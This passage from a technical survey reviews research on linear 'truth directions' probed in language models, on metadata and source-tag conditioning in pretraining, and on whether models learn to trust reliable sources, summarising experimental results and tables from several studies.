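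Negation can cause a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means a perfect reversal. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on simple affirmative statements of fact separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored about 0 on the negated versions, so they rated "Surat is not in India" as true. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

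How broadly a probe works thus depends on the layer and on the examples used to train it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but they often failed on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on one form of lying scored about 0.28 on more basic sets of true and false statements. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the activations contain a direction that works broadly, but finding it requires examples of the cases where narrower directions fail.

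### Why training might produce a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why next-token prediction would create such directions. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page with claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to include claims that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second. This resembles the idea that models group authors into personas, but here the model needs no clues from style.

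Ravfogel and colleagues drew evidence that falsehoods cluster from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether events were real. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. If these had been scattered at random, both events would have been false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This evidence is indirect because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place contains a "false" event.

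The main experiment used artificial data. Each training example consisted of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "Sherlock Holmes's creator, Doyle; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. Once a model has memorized the correct attributes, it can still improve its predictions by using the first pair to infer whether the second attribute will be correct. If there are very many possible attributes, the saving on that prediction is

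H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiment. The smaller amount was still enough to make a one-layer model learn the distinction.

The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches (groups of examples processed together in training), it memorized the correct attribute for each of 512 subjects. At this stage, it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was false. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a probe suddenly became able to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first was false.

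The separation came from comparing the attribute in the text with the one in memory. In a simplified version of the model, the layer adds the stored attribute and subtracts the observed one, and it does something similar with the subject. These operations leave a vector whose squared length is

- α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂² for a false statement, and
- (α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)² for a true one,

where the α's are the strengths of the two subject terms and the β's those of the two attribute terms. When the statement is true, the terms partly or wholly cancel, so the remaining vector is shorter. The model then rescales the total to a fixed length. With less left over from the comparison, the prediction of the next attribute takes up more of that length, and the model becomes more confident. This rescaling also makes true and false statements separable along a single direction.

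In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data, so the mechanism would classify a widespread misquotation such as "Elementary, my dear Watson" as true. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small models trained on sentences about real people and places, one type of fact at a time. They consider the one-layer model a proof of concept and think it unlikely that large models use exactly the same mechanism.

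### Familiar fiction and pure invention

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tests how fictional and invented statements affect the way 21 models judge truths about cities, medicines and words. It classes both kinds of statement as neither true nor false. One fictional statement places Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean, and one invented statement places the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. Some invented statements imitate the letter patterns of the real-world statements and others imitate those of the fictional ones, so that strange spelling alone would not explain a difference between the effects of fictional and invented statements.

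The researchers gave each model 100 fictional or invented statements in context, followed by a true statement about the real world. The model had to choose whether this last statement was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model had accepted without the added context but no longer accepted with it. The medians across models for two of the subjects were as follows:

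| Statements in context | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, imitating real-world statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, imitating fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in their stories | 17% | 29% |

The models retracted more statements after seeing a hundred statements about unknown places than after seeing a hundred about places from stories. The difference was smaller for medicines. Familiarity may be the reason, but the models might also have treated a page of meaningless names as a sign that the whole exercise was nonsense. Answers of "neither" and "false" both counted as retractions. Models often retracted statements that were obscure or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

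The study also includes a version with probes. The researchers refitted each probe with the fictional or invented statements labeled as true, then counted how many factually true statements it newly rejected. The rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Even alongside the figures in the table, these rates can't show whether models hold on to the truth internally while their answers change, because the prompts changed what the model read, whereas the probe test changed only the labels and used the same activations throughout. The low rates show that a probe can count Bikini Bottom as a real place and still classify Surat as real, but not what happens inside a model that has just read a hundred statements about places like Norminsk.

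### Whether models use what probes read

A probe may detect a difference that doesn't affect the model's answers. Researchers test for this by altering the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answers change. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the activations toward the true side tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, so the direction, or something close to it, does influence what this model predicts.

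In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues studied how one statement affects a model's judgment of another. A model that reads "Four children are playing in some water" should become more inclined to treat "The children are wet" as true, and probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models detected such shifts. In an experiment on science questions, the researchers moved the activations for the first statement along the probe's true–false direction, toward false, and the probe's score for a conclusion that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that models use that direction to draw inferences, though the experiment measured the probe's score and not the model's answers.

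Schouten and colleagues also found that, for probes fitted on statements without context, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often moved the score about as much as a relevant sentence did. Including relevant sentences in the fitting data reduced the effect of irrelevant text but did not remove it.

In some contexts, a probe's reading reverses. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to find a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, pairing yes/no questions with both possible answers. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The model followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have been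 detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one in ordinary conversation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer if it is fitted only to examples from contexts in which the model complies with its instructions. Adding contexts in which the two differ allowed a probe to recover the truth perfectly in the study's main task. The model therefore still represented the truth when the first probe failed to find it.

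As a similar precaution, Lampinen and colleagues refitted their probe with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed two longer conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the power of chakras, spiritual energy centers in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but its readings reversed for questions on the topic of each conversation. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading flipped with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects the role the model is currently playing, not a lasting change in what it knows.

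Openly fictional text had much less effect. After a user requested and received a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the probe's readings on related questions barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. This is reassuring for a model with a Holmes novel in context, because an explicit fictional frame seems to keep the story's claims from passing as facts. But the evidence comes from only two stories and a handful of conversations. The researchers also read the activations after supplying the answers, so they could not establish whether these representations cause a model to answer as it does. In separate tests, altering the activations sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

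Finetuning a model to play a role can leave a probe's readings almost unchanged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play characters from the past, using 300 in-character answers for each. When asked who it was, the model stayed in character 98.4% of the time. The researchers then probed false claims that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's view that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the claims 14.2% of the time. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.124, and the model defended the claims 62.3% of the time.

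Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and one of their results is consistent with this. The outdated claims scored 0.43 after the lighter training, a rise of only 0.05, so they probably scored well above ordinary falsehoods before it. Old scientific theories appear in many books, often in the words of people who accepted them, and a probe that partly measured familiarity would give them a middling score like this. The same doubt applies when researchers use probes to judge whether a model has come to believe a false claim they planted.

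## How source tags change what a model stores

Developers usually discard a web page's address before pretraining and keep only the text, so a page from a Sherlock Holmes fan site differs from a page from a London archive only in its wording. Metadata conditioning restores this information by training a model to predict each document given its source tag. In experiments, this has helped models learn from less data and store more useful facts in the same number of parameters. There is less evidence that it makes their answers more accurate.

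### Training with tags

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version of the method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by the text of the page. The model reads the address, but training doesn't penalize it for failing to predict the address. If T is the tag and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the document, the penalty is

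−Σ log P(xᵢ | T, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula without T. The tag therefore affects training only by helping the model predict the text that follows.

The researchers leave out the tags for the last 10% of training because people rarely put a web address in front of their questions, and a model trained only on tagged text does badly without a tag. When Gao and colleagues kept the tags to the end, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 50.3% on ten multiple-choice tests given without tags, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without them. Finishing on untagged text raised the average to 56.7%. Mixing the untagged documents in throughout training worked nearly as well, at 56.4%.

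At least one large model was trained with a version of this method. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion of its parameters at a time. Its training texts began with labels giving their content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model also had to predict these labels. The developers later stopped penalizing its errors in predicting them, assuming it had learned to use the labels by then.

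### What a tag can do for a disputed fact

Suppose web pages disagree about whether Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in Doyle's stories. One reliable source, perhaps the journal of a Doyle society, supplies 20% of the text on the subject and is right 95% of the time. The rest of the text is right only 30% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies without tags will give the right answer a probability of

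0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43.

Because all the wrong pages repeat the same myth, the myth has a probability of 0.57, and a model that always chooses the most probable answer will be wrong. A model trained on tagged text gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 when the prompt starts with the reliable source's tag.

Training rewards the model for learning this difference between sources. When a page can give only two possible answers, the average loss for predicting which one it gives is 0.99 bits without tags and 0.76 bits with them. Nobody has to label the sources as reliable or unreliable. But training rewards accurate imitation of each source, so the model also learns to repeat the myth 70% of the time after the tag of an unreliable source.

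Without a tag, the model can still use the style of the prompt. Suppose a question is worded in a way that is eight times likelier in the reliable source than elsewhere. Before considering the style, the odds that the text comes from the reliable source are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by eight makes them 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. The right answer then has a probability of

2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.30 ≈ 0.73.

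A style only 1.8 times as likely in the reliable source would make the right answer as likely as the myth. The persona hypothesis describes this kind of inference from style to author. A tag replaces the inference with certainty, so it should help most when the text gives little indication of where it came from.

These figures assume that the model learns every frequency perfectly and has room to store what it learns. A real model has limited room, and tags can affect how it uses that room.

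### Storing facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They generated biographies of invented people with randomly chosen details, so they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, to specify. A university was one of 300, or about 8 bits. Adding the person's pronoun, birth city, field of study and employer brought the total to 47.6 bits per person.

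To measure how much of this a trained model had stored, the researchers added up its penalties on these details, in bits, and subtracted the sum from 47.6. A model that predicted every detail with certainty scored the full 47.6 bits, and one that spread its probability evenly over the possibilities scored zero. The researchers also gave credit for knowing which names existed. For a million names drawn from 160 million possibilities, this adds about 7 bits per person, bringing the maximum for details and names together to roughly 55 million bits.

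A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it has stored divided by its number of parameters. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. A model would thus need about 27 million parameters to store the million biographies after 1,000 exposures to each.

Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with junk. Seven eighths of the training text described people from a separate population of 100 million. That population was so large that each person appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. In a second version, every useful biography began with the same special token. The table shows how much the model's capacity for the useful facts fell compared with training with 100 exposures and no junk.

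| Exposures to each useful fact | Loss of capacity without the token | Loss of capacity with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | not tested |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | not tested |

With the token, three times as many exposures were enough to make up for the junk, while even ten times as many did not fully make up for it without the token. The token had no meaning at the start of training, so the model must have learned that the text after it was worth memorizing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They expect that if every page carried its domain name, a model would learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

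Junk did harm when it contained an endless supply of facts that were too rare to learn. In web data, these might be the serial numbers of random products. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm.

The experiment tested how well a model stores information, not whether it can tell what is true. The junk biographies didn't contradict the useful ones, which were useful only in that they recurred. A token in front of a large, consistent set of falsehoods would presumably help a model store those just as efficiently. Tags therefore favor the truth only if the reliable sites are also the ones whose content is worth memorizing.

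### Faster learning from real web pages

On real text, the clearest benefit of tags is that models need less data. The 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model reached an average score of 56.7% after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion. With the same amount of data, Gao and colleagues found small improvements of 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points at four model sizes. Each result comes from a single training run. Repeating the last tenth of one run with different data changed the average by only about 0.1 points, but this doesn't show how much complete runs would vary.

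Tags seem to speed up training mainly by showing the model which documents belong together. Knowing what an address means, such as that Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, seems to add little. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average was still 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model did about as well, at 56.6%, while keeping only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

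This fits the example of the Doyle society's journal, because the model can learn how often the journal's pages are right just by recognizing them as a group. The researchers suggest that the benefit may arise because the model prioritizes groups it learns more from, as in the junk experiment, or because it organizes what it learns better.

Later studies suggest the benefit is less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tried full web addresses, quality scores from 0 to 5, and 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the addresses helped, and the model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model's performance after 100 billion.

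But this gain appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples before each question. The model with addresses then averaged 47.8% on nine tests, and the ordinary model averaged 46.7%. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding quality scores to the addresses removed the gain. Fan and colleagues also tried the original MeCo method and got no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

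A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the labels in the earlier study were too coarse. Three-level quality scores made no difference, but two-digit scores raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%, and so did open-ended descriptions of topic and format. This supports the idea that tags work by grouping documents, provided the groups are narrow enough. Combining web addresses with the detailed quality scores sped up early training but had no lasting benefit.

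Some of the gain may not come from information about the source. When the researchers put the same five meaningless tokens before nearly every text, the average still rose to 47.1%. The model had apparently learned to use these tokens to track a document's quality, since its attention to them differed between good and bad documents.

*Beyond URLs* also shows why a lower penalty during training can be misleading. The end of a web address often summarizes the page, as "wiki/Metadata" does, so a model can predict some of the text by copying words from the address. This makes training look faster without adding to what the model stores. On the tests, models trained with only the site's name averaged 47.2%, compared with 46.9% for the end of the address and 47.7% for the full address.

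The researchers also tried putting the tag at the end of the document and training the model to predict it. This helped less. The best of these models needed 80 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, compared with 60 billion when the best tags were at the start.

### When the tag is missing

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, suggest why tags might help only with longer prompts. They trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar built its strings in five steps, and each step followed one of two sets of rules, which made 32 possible grammars. A full tag identified the set of rules used at every step, and a partial tag covered only the first step or the first three. Half of the training strings had a tag, and the rest had blanks in its place.

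The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without a tag, and checked whether it could complete the string in a way that one of the grammars allowed. These are the proportions of correct completions:

| Length of prompt (symbols) | No tags in training | Tags for three steps | Full tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
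| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

With prompts of five symbols, the models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely. With longer prompts, they caught up, and the models trained with partial tags did slightly better than those trained without tags. These differences did not show up in average performance at predicting the next symbol, which was practically the same for every model when the tags were absent.

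Higuchi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a prompt x, a continuation y and possible tags j,

P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(y | x, j) × P(j | x).

The first factor is what to write if the source is known, and the second is how likely each source is, given the prompt. Tags make the first factor easier to learn. But a model that can read the source from a tag gets less practice at inferring it from the text, so it learns the second factor less well. Probes confirmed that after short prompts, the models trained with detailed tags held less information about which grammar was in use.

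In the disputed quotation example, the 73% figure depended on the model recognizing the reliable source's style. If tags had kept it from learning to recognize that style, it would fall back on the overall proportions and give the right answer a probability of only 43%. It would still have stored what the Doyle society's journal says, but an ordinary question would not be enough to retrieve it. MeCo's final phase on untagged text gives a model some practice at inferring the source from the text itself. It is uncertain whether this is enough, especially for short questions, because the artificial grammars are much simpler than human language and Higuchi and colleagues mixed tagged and untagged strings throughout training.

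### Are tagged models more accurate?

Most of the scores so far are averages over tests of common sense, physical reasoning and story completion, as well as facts. Two of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used are more relevant here. MMLU consists of exam questions from many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA of questions about common misconceptions. In each cell, the first score is for ordinary training and the second is for MeCo.

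| Parameters | Average of ten tests | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5%, 51.7% | 32.7%, 32.8% | 39.2%, 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7%, 56.7% | 36.1%, 36.3% | 35.2%, 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 59.2%, 59.8% | 39.8%, 39.7% | 38.1%, 36.4% |
| 8 billion | 57.8%, 58.4% | 39.2%, 39.5% | 35.2%, 35.0% |

Tags made almost no difference to scores on the exam questions. On misconceptions, they helped the 1.6-billion-parameter model, and this also held for two other collections of web text, but models of other sizes did slightly worse or about the same. The most consistent gains were on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, where scores rose by 2 to 5 points at every size. Tags may therefore help models with some kinds of facts, but they did not improve accuracy in general.

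TruthfulQA scores can also fall as a model learns more. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% after 16 billion tokens and 35.2% after 160 billion, while its average over all ten tests rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. It presumably learned myths along with everything else. The tagged model's score also fell, from 41.8% after 32 billion tokens to 38.5%, so tags did not prevent the decline.

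A tag might be more useful if the person asking the question supplies it. Gao and colleagues put web addresses, some of them invented, in front of test questions. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's barely changed. The invented address used for OpenBookQA, www.factquizmaster.com, raised the MeCo model's score on that test only from 51.2% to 51.6%. On TruthfulQA, another invented address, www.factcheckfun.com, added 1.6 points for the MeCo model and 1.9 for the ordinary one, so that gain evidently didn't require training with tags.

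Real web addresses made a larger difference when the prompt contained no worked examples. Putting factmonster.com, a trivia site, before the questions raised the MeCo model's score on a common-sense test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while using 4chan.org, an anonymous forum, instead lowered it to 53.6%.

The most direct evidence on truthfulness comes from Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*. They used a small language model to label web pages by source, such as "Academic" or "Community", by kind of content, and by how long the information was likely to remain valid. Then they continued training the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on eight billion tokens of labeled text. Without any label in the prompt, its TruthfulQA score was 36.6%, close to the 36.3% it had started with. Adding labels to the prompt changed the score as follows:

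| Labels in the prompt | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Personal posts on x.com, opinion, short-lived | 34.8% |
| 4chan, opinion, short-lived | 35.1% |
| Reddit, discussion, short-lived | 35.4% |
| None | 36.6% |
| Official academic documents, instructional, long-term | 37.9% |
| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned how sources relate to reliability. The order of the scores supports this, but the labels for reliable sources also differ from the others in content and expected lifetime, so the source alone may not explain the order. The scores for the two reliable sources differ almost as much as those for academic documents and 4chan. An FAQ page has the same format as the test, which may explain part of its advantage. Even with the best label, the model answered most questions incorrectly.

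One label is for narrative fiction and could mark a Holmes story, but the truthfulness experiment compared only sources of different reliability. Li and colleagues also report that smaller models trained from scratch learned about 30% faster. The labeling is fairly subjective, and the small model agreed with larger commercial ones on about 82% of the source and content labels and 76% of the expected lifetime labels.

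Tags can also help a model choose between answers that are correct in different places. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model may know both facts yet always give the American answer. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on news articles with or without each article's web address, country and continent. It then tested them on 1,700 questions that didn't mention a country, each with two different countries supplied in the prompt.

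The researchers counted how often changing the country shifted a model's preferences toward the right answer in both cases. At three billion parameters, the rate was 24.1% for models trained with tags and 21.4% for those trained without. At one billion, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%. Most of the ability to switch therefore came from the country in the prompt and the larger model size, and tags in training added less than three points. This is still the closest test on real text of the idea behind the disputed quotation, that a model stores competing answers and uses the source to select one. But neither answer in this test was false, so the result doesn't show that tags help models reject errors.

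### Teaching a model to name its sources

A model trained by metadata conditioning can learn what a given source tends to publish, but it doesn't learn to name the source of a claim. The tag always comes first and doesn't count toward the penalty, so the model never has to produce it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to name its sources in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*.

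The researchers created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave every document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents, then finetuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and follow each answer with the right identifier. They tested whether it could do the same for the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in the initial training.

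Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of a document, didn't work. When it came at the end, the model learned to produce it after an entire document, but a question usually concerns a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this problem. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time, though the software allowed it to choose only identifiers that existed.

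Repeating the identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. A more efficient solution was to put the identifier once, at the end of the document, and train the model to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. This did less damage to the model's general language ability but made every answer longer.

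The training also seemed to improve the answers. With repeated identifiers, 88.8% were correct, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. With random eight-digit numbers instead of pieces of surnames, 95.9% of answers were correct, although the model named the right document only 39.8% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the identifiers tie the model's answers more closely to its training documents. All the documents were true within their invented world, so the gain was in recall, not in detecting false claims.

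Naming sources would be harder with real text, where a fact such as Holmes's address appears in thousands of documents. In the experiment, each fact appeared in only one document and in copies of it with the sentences reordered. Those copies were essential for naming sources, since spreading the same facts over several different documents improved only the answers. To limit the overhead, Khalifa and colleagues propose using identifiers only for sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A model trained that way could cite a source for a true claim, but users would get no warning when a claim came from a novel.

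## Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model trained on tagged text can learn that a Doyle society's journal is usually right about Holmes and that an anonymous forum is usually wrong. This might affect only how the model continues text with each tag, or it might also affect what the model learns from each source later. Suppose the journal and the forum each publish a new claim, and the model trains on both. If a source's record affects learning, the model should be more likely to repeat the journal's claim when asked a relevant question that doesn't name a source. Experiments with invented data show that this can happen, but changing which sources seem authoritative in more realistic documents has made little difference.

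### Reliable and unreliable definitions

The main experiment is in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it arises from ordinary training, without a method designed to produce it.

The researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias and wrote two kinds of training text. Definitions linked an alias to a name, while questions and answers used the alias to give facts about the person, such as their occupation or nationality. Every definition started with a tag, a random six-character string that meant nothing to the model at first.

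In the first stage of finetuning, one tag always marked reliable definitions and the other always marked unreliable ones. The reliable tag might introduce a definition of "xyz" as Cleopatra, and the answer in a separate training example would be that xyz was a queen. The unreliable tag might introduce a definition of "abc" as Socrates, although the answer in another example was that abc lived in the UK. Remembering a definition therefore helped the model predict the answers only when the definition had the reliable tag.

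The second stage gave definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. A definition with the reliable tag might give "bgn" as an alias for Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag might give "qwe" as an alias for Curie. Nothing in the new data contradicted either definition. The researchers then asked the model what bgn and qwe did for a living. If it answered that qwe was a scientist, it had internalized the definition.

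The model internalized more of the new definitions with the reliable tag than of those with the other tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference, measured over 20 runs with different tags and aliases, as small but significant. When they asked for the person's name directly, the model gave fewer correct answers overall, but the difference between the tags was larger.

The model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had learned both texts, but it made more use of the reliable ones when answering. The second stage did not reward this behavior, since it contained no answers that the definitions could help predict.

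### What the effect depends on

The gap between the tags grew as the tags predicted more reliably which definitions were right. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the model ignored the tags and internalized definitions based on whether they fit the answers. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model internalized false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, so the tag outweighed the evidence about the particular alias. A model that learned this way from real text could absorb a reliable journal's occasional mistakes even if other pages contradicted them.

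The effect also depended on word order. Definitions usually gave the tag first, then the alias, then the name, as in "xyz Cleopatra" after a tag. When the researchers asked for the name directly, the effect appeared only if the name came last in the definition. If the alias came after the name, the model did poorly with either tag. Models finetuned on statements in one order often fail at reversed questions, as in the earlier example of Daphne Barrington.

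Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The task requires some knowledge of history, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition conflicts with an answer. But the effect doesn't depend on language pretraining. It also appeared weakly in a very small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle and in an image model trained on grids of handwritten digits with a pattern of pixels as the tag. The results for T5, a model of a different design, were much less clear. In two-stage training, the first-stage difference between the tags was barely visible on questions about people, and there was no apparent effect on questions about books and films.

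In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. When they trained a model on both stages' data at once, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one. The two-stage result doesn't show whether the model had learned to favor the reliable source or mainly to discount the unreliable one. The difference matters to developers because most sources in a new batch of text may have no track record.

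### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first concerns gradients. For each training example, the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the penalty fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question and its answer. A small step of size η on the definition changes the penalty on the question by about

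−η (g_d · g_q).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more probable. If they are perpendicular, the model can learn the definition's wording without getting better at answering the question.

To compare the directions, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

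(g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| |g_q|).

After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the gradients were already better aligned for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one. The first stage had thus changed the weights so that text with the reliable tag would have more influence on later answers.

This alignment may arise because models train on small batches of examples. Earlier research suggests that small batches favor weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches get larger. The effect of the tags also weakened with larger batches, and it practically disappeared when a batch included nearly the entire dataset. However, larger batches also made the model's answers worse for every kind of definition, so the experiment doesn't establish that gradient alignment explains the weaker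 effect.

The second proposed mechanism, selective retrieval, works when the model answers a question. During the first stage, the model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, then learn to use the ones that help. New definitions with the reliable tag would be stored like the earlier reliable ones, so the model would use them too.

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations while it answered questions about the aliases. The probes could not detect which tag an alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. They succeeded only when the alias came before the tag in the definition. So in the standard order, with the tag first, the model probably doesn't retrieve a definition's tag and use it to decide whether to rely on the definition. It could still have learned to retrieve information only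 from where reliable definitions are stored, which would give it nothing useful for other aliases. The researchers find this plausible but can't explain why a probe wouldn't detect the difference.

Even when the tag can't be found, a model may retain other information about how it learned a fact. In *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that includes the work on tags, probes distinguished, with about 90% accuracy, facts learned early in finetuning from facts learned late.

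Krasheninnikov and colleagues see some value in saying that the model learns to read one tag as "this is true" and the other as "this is false", but they doubt that this description would have predicted the result. They also tried the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without a first stage. The model was better at naming the person when the tag was "is", but no better at answering questions about attributes such as the person's country. Evidently, a model that knows what a tag means won't necessarily learn accordingly.

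### When sources contradict each other

In the second stage of that experiment, the two tags never marked competing claims about the same alias, although sources on the web often disagree. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested conflicting sources with the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). They finetuned it on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with TechNews in a set proportion of cases. They then asked the model about the other 20.

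| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model repeated TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right about three quarters of the chatbots, the model followed it on more than nine tenths of the rest, rather than matching the proportion in the data. This effect is much stronger than that of the random tags, perhaps because the model had to choose between two rival descriptions and a modest preference could decide every case. The test also required the model only to recall a description. Early tests of whether it would behave like the chatbot that the better source described were inconclusive.

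Models also learn to prefer some sources over others during pretraining. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details, and five texts in another style gave a different set. The preference score was the percentage of the time that the model gave a higher probability to the details from the first style, so 50% meant no preference.

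| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
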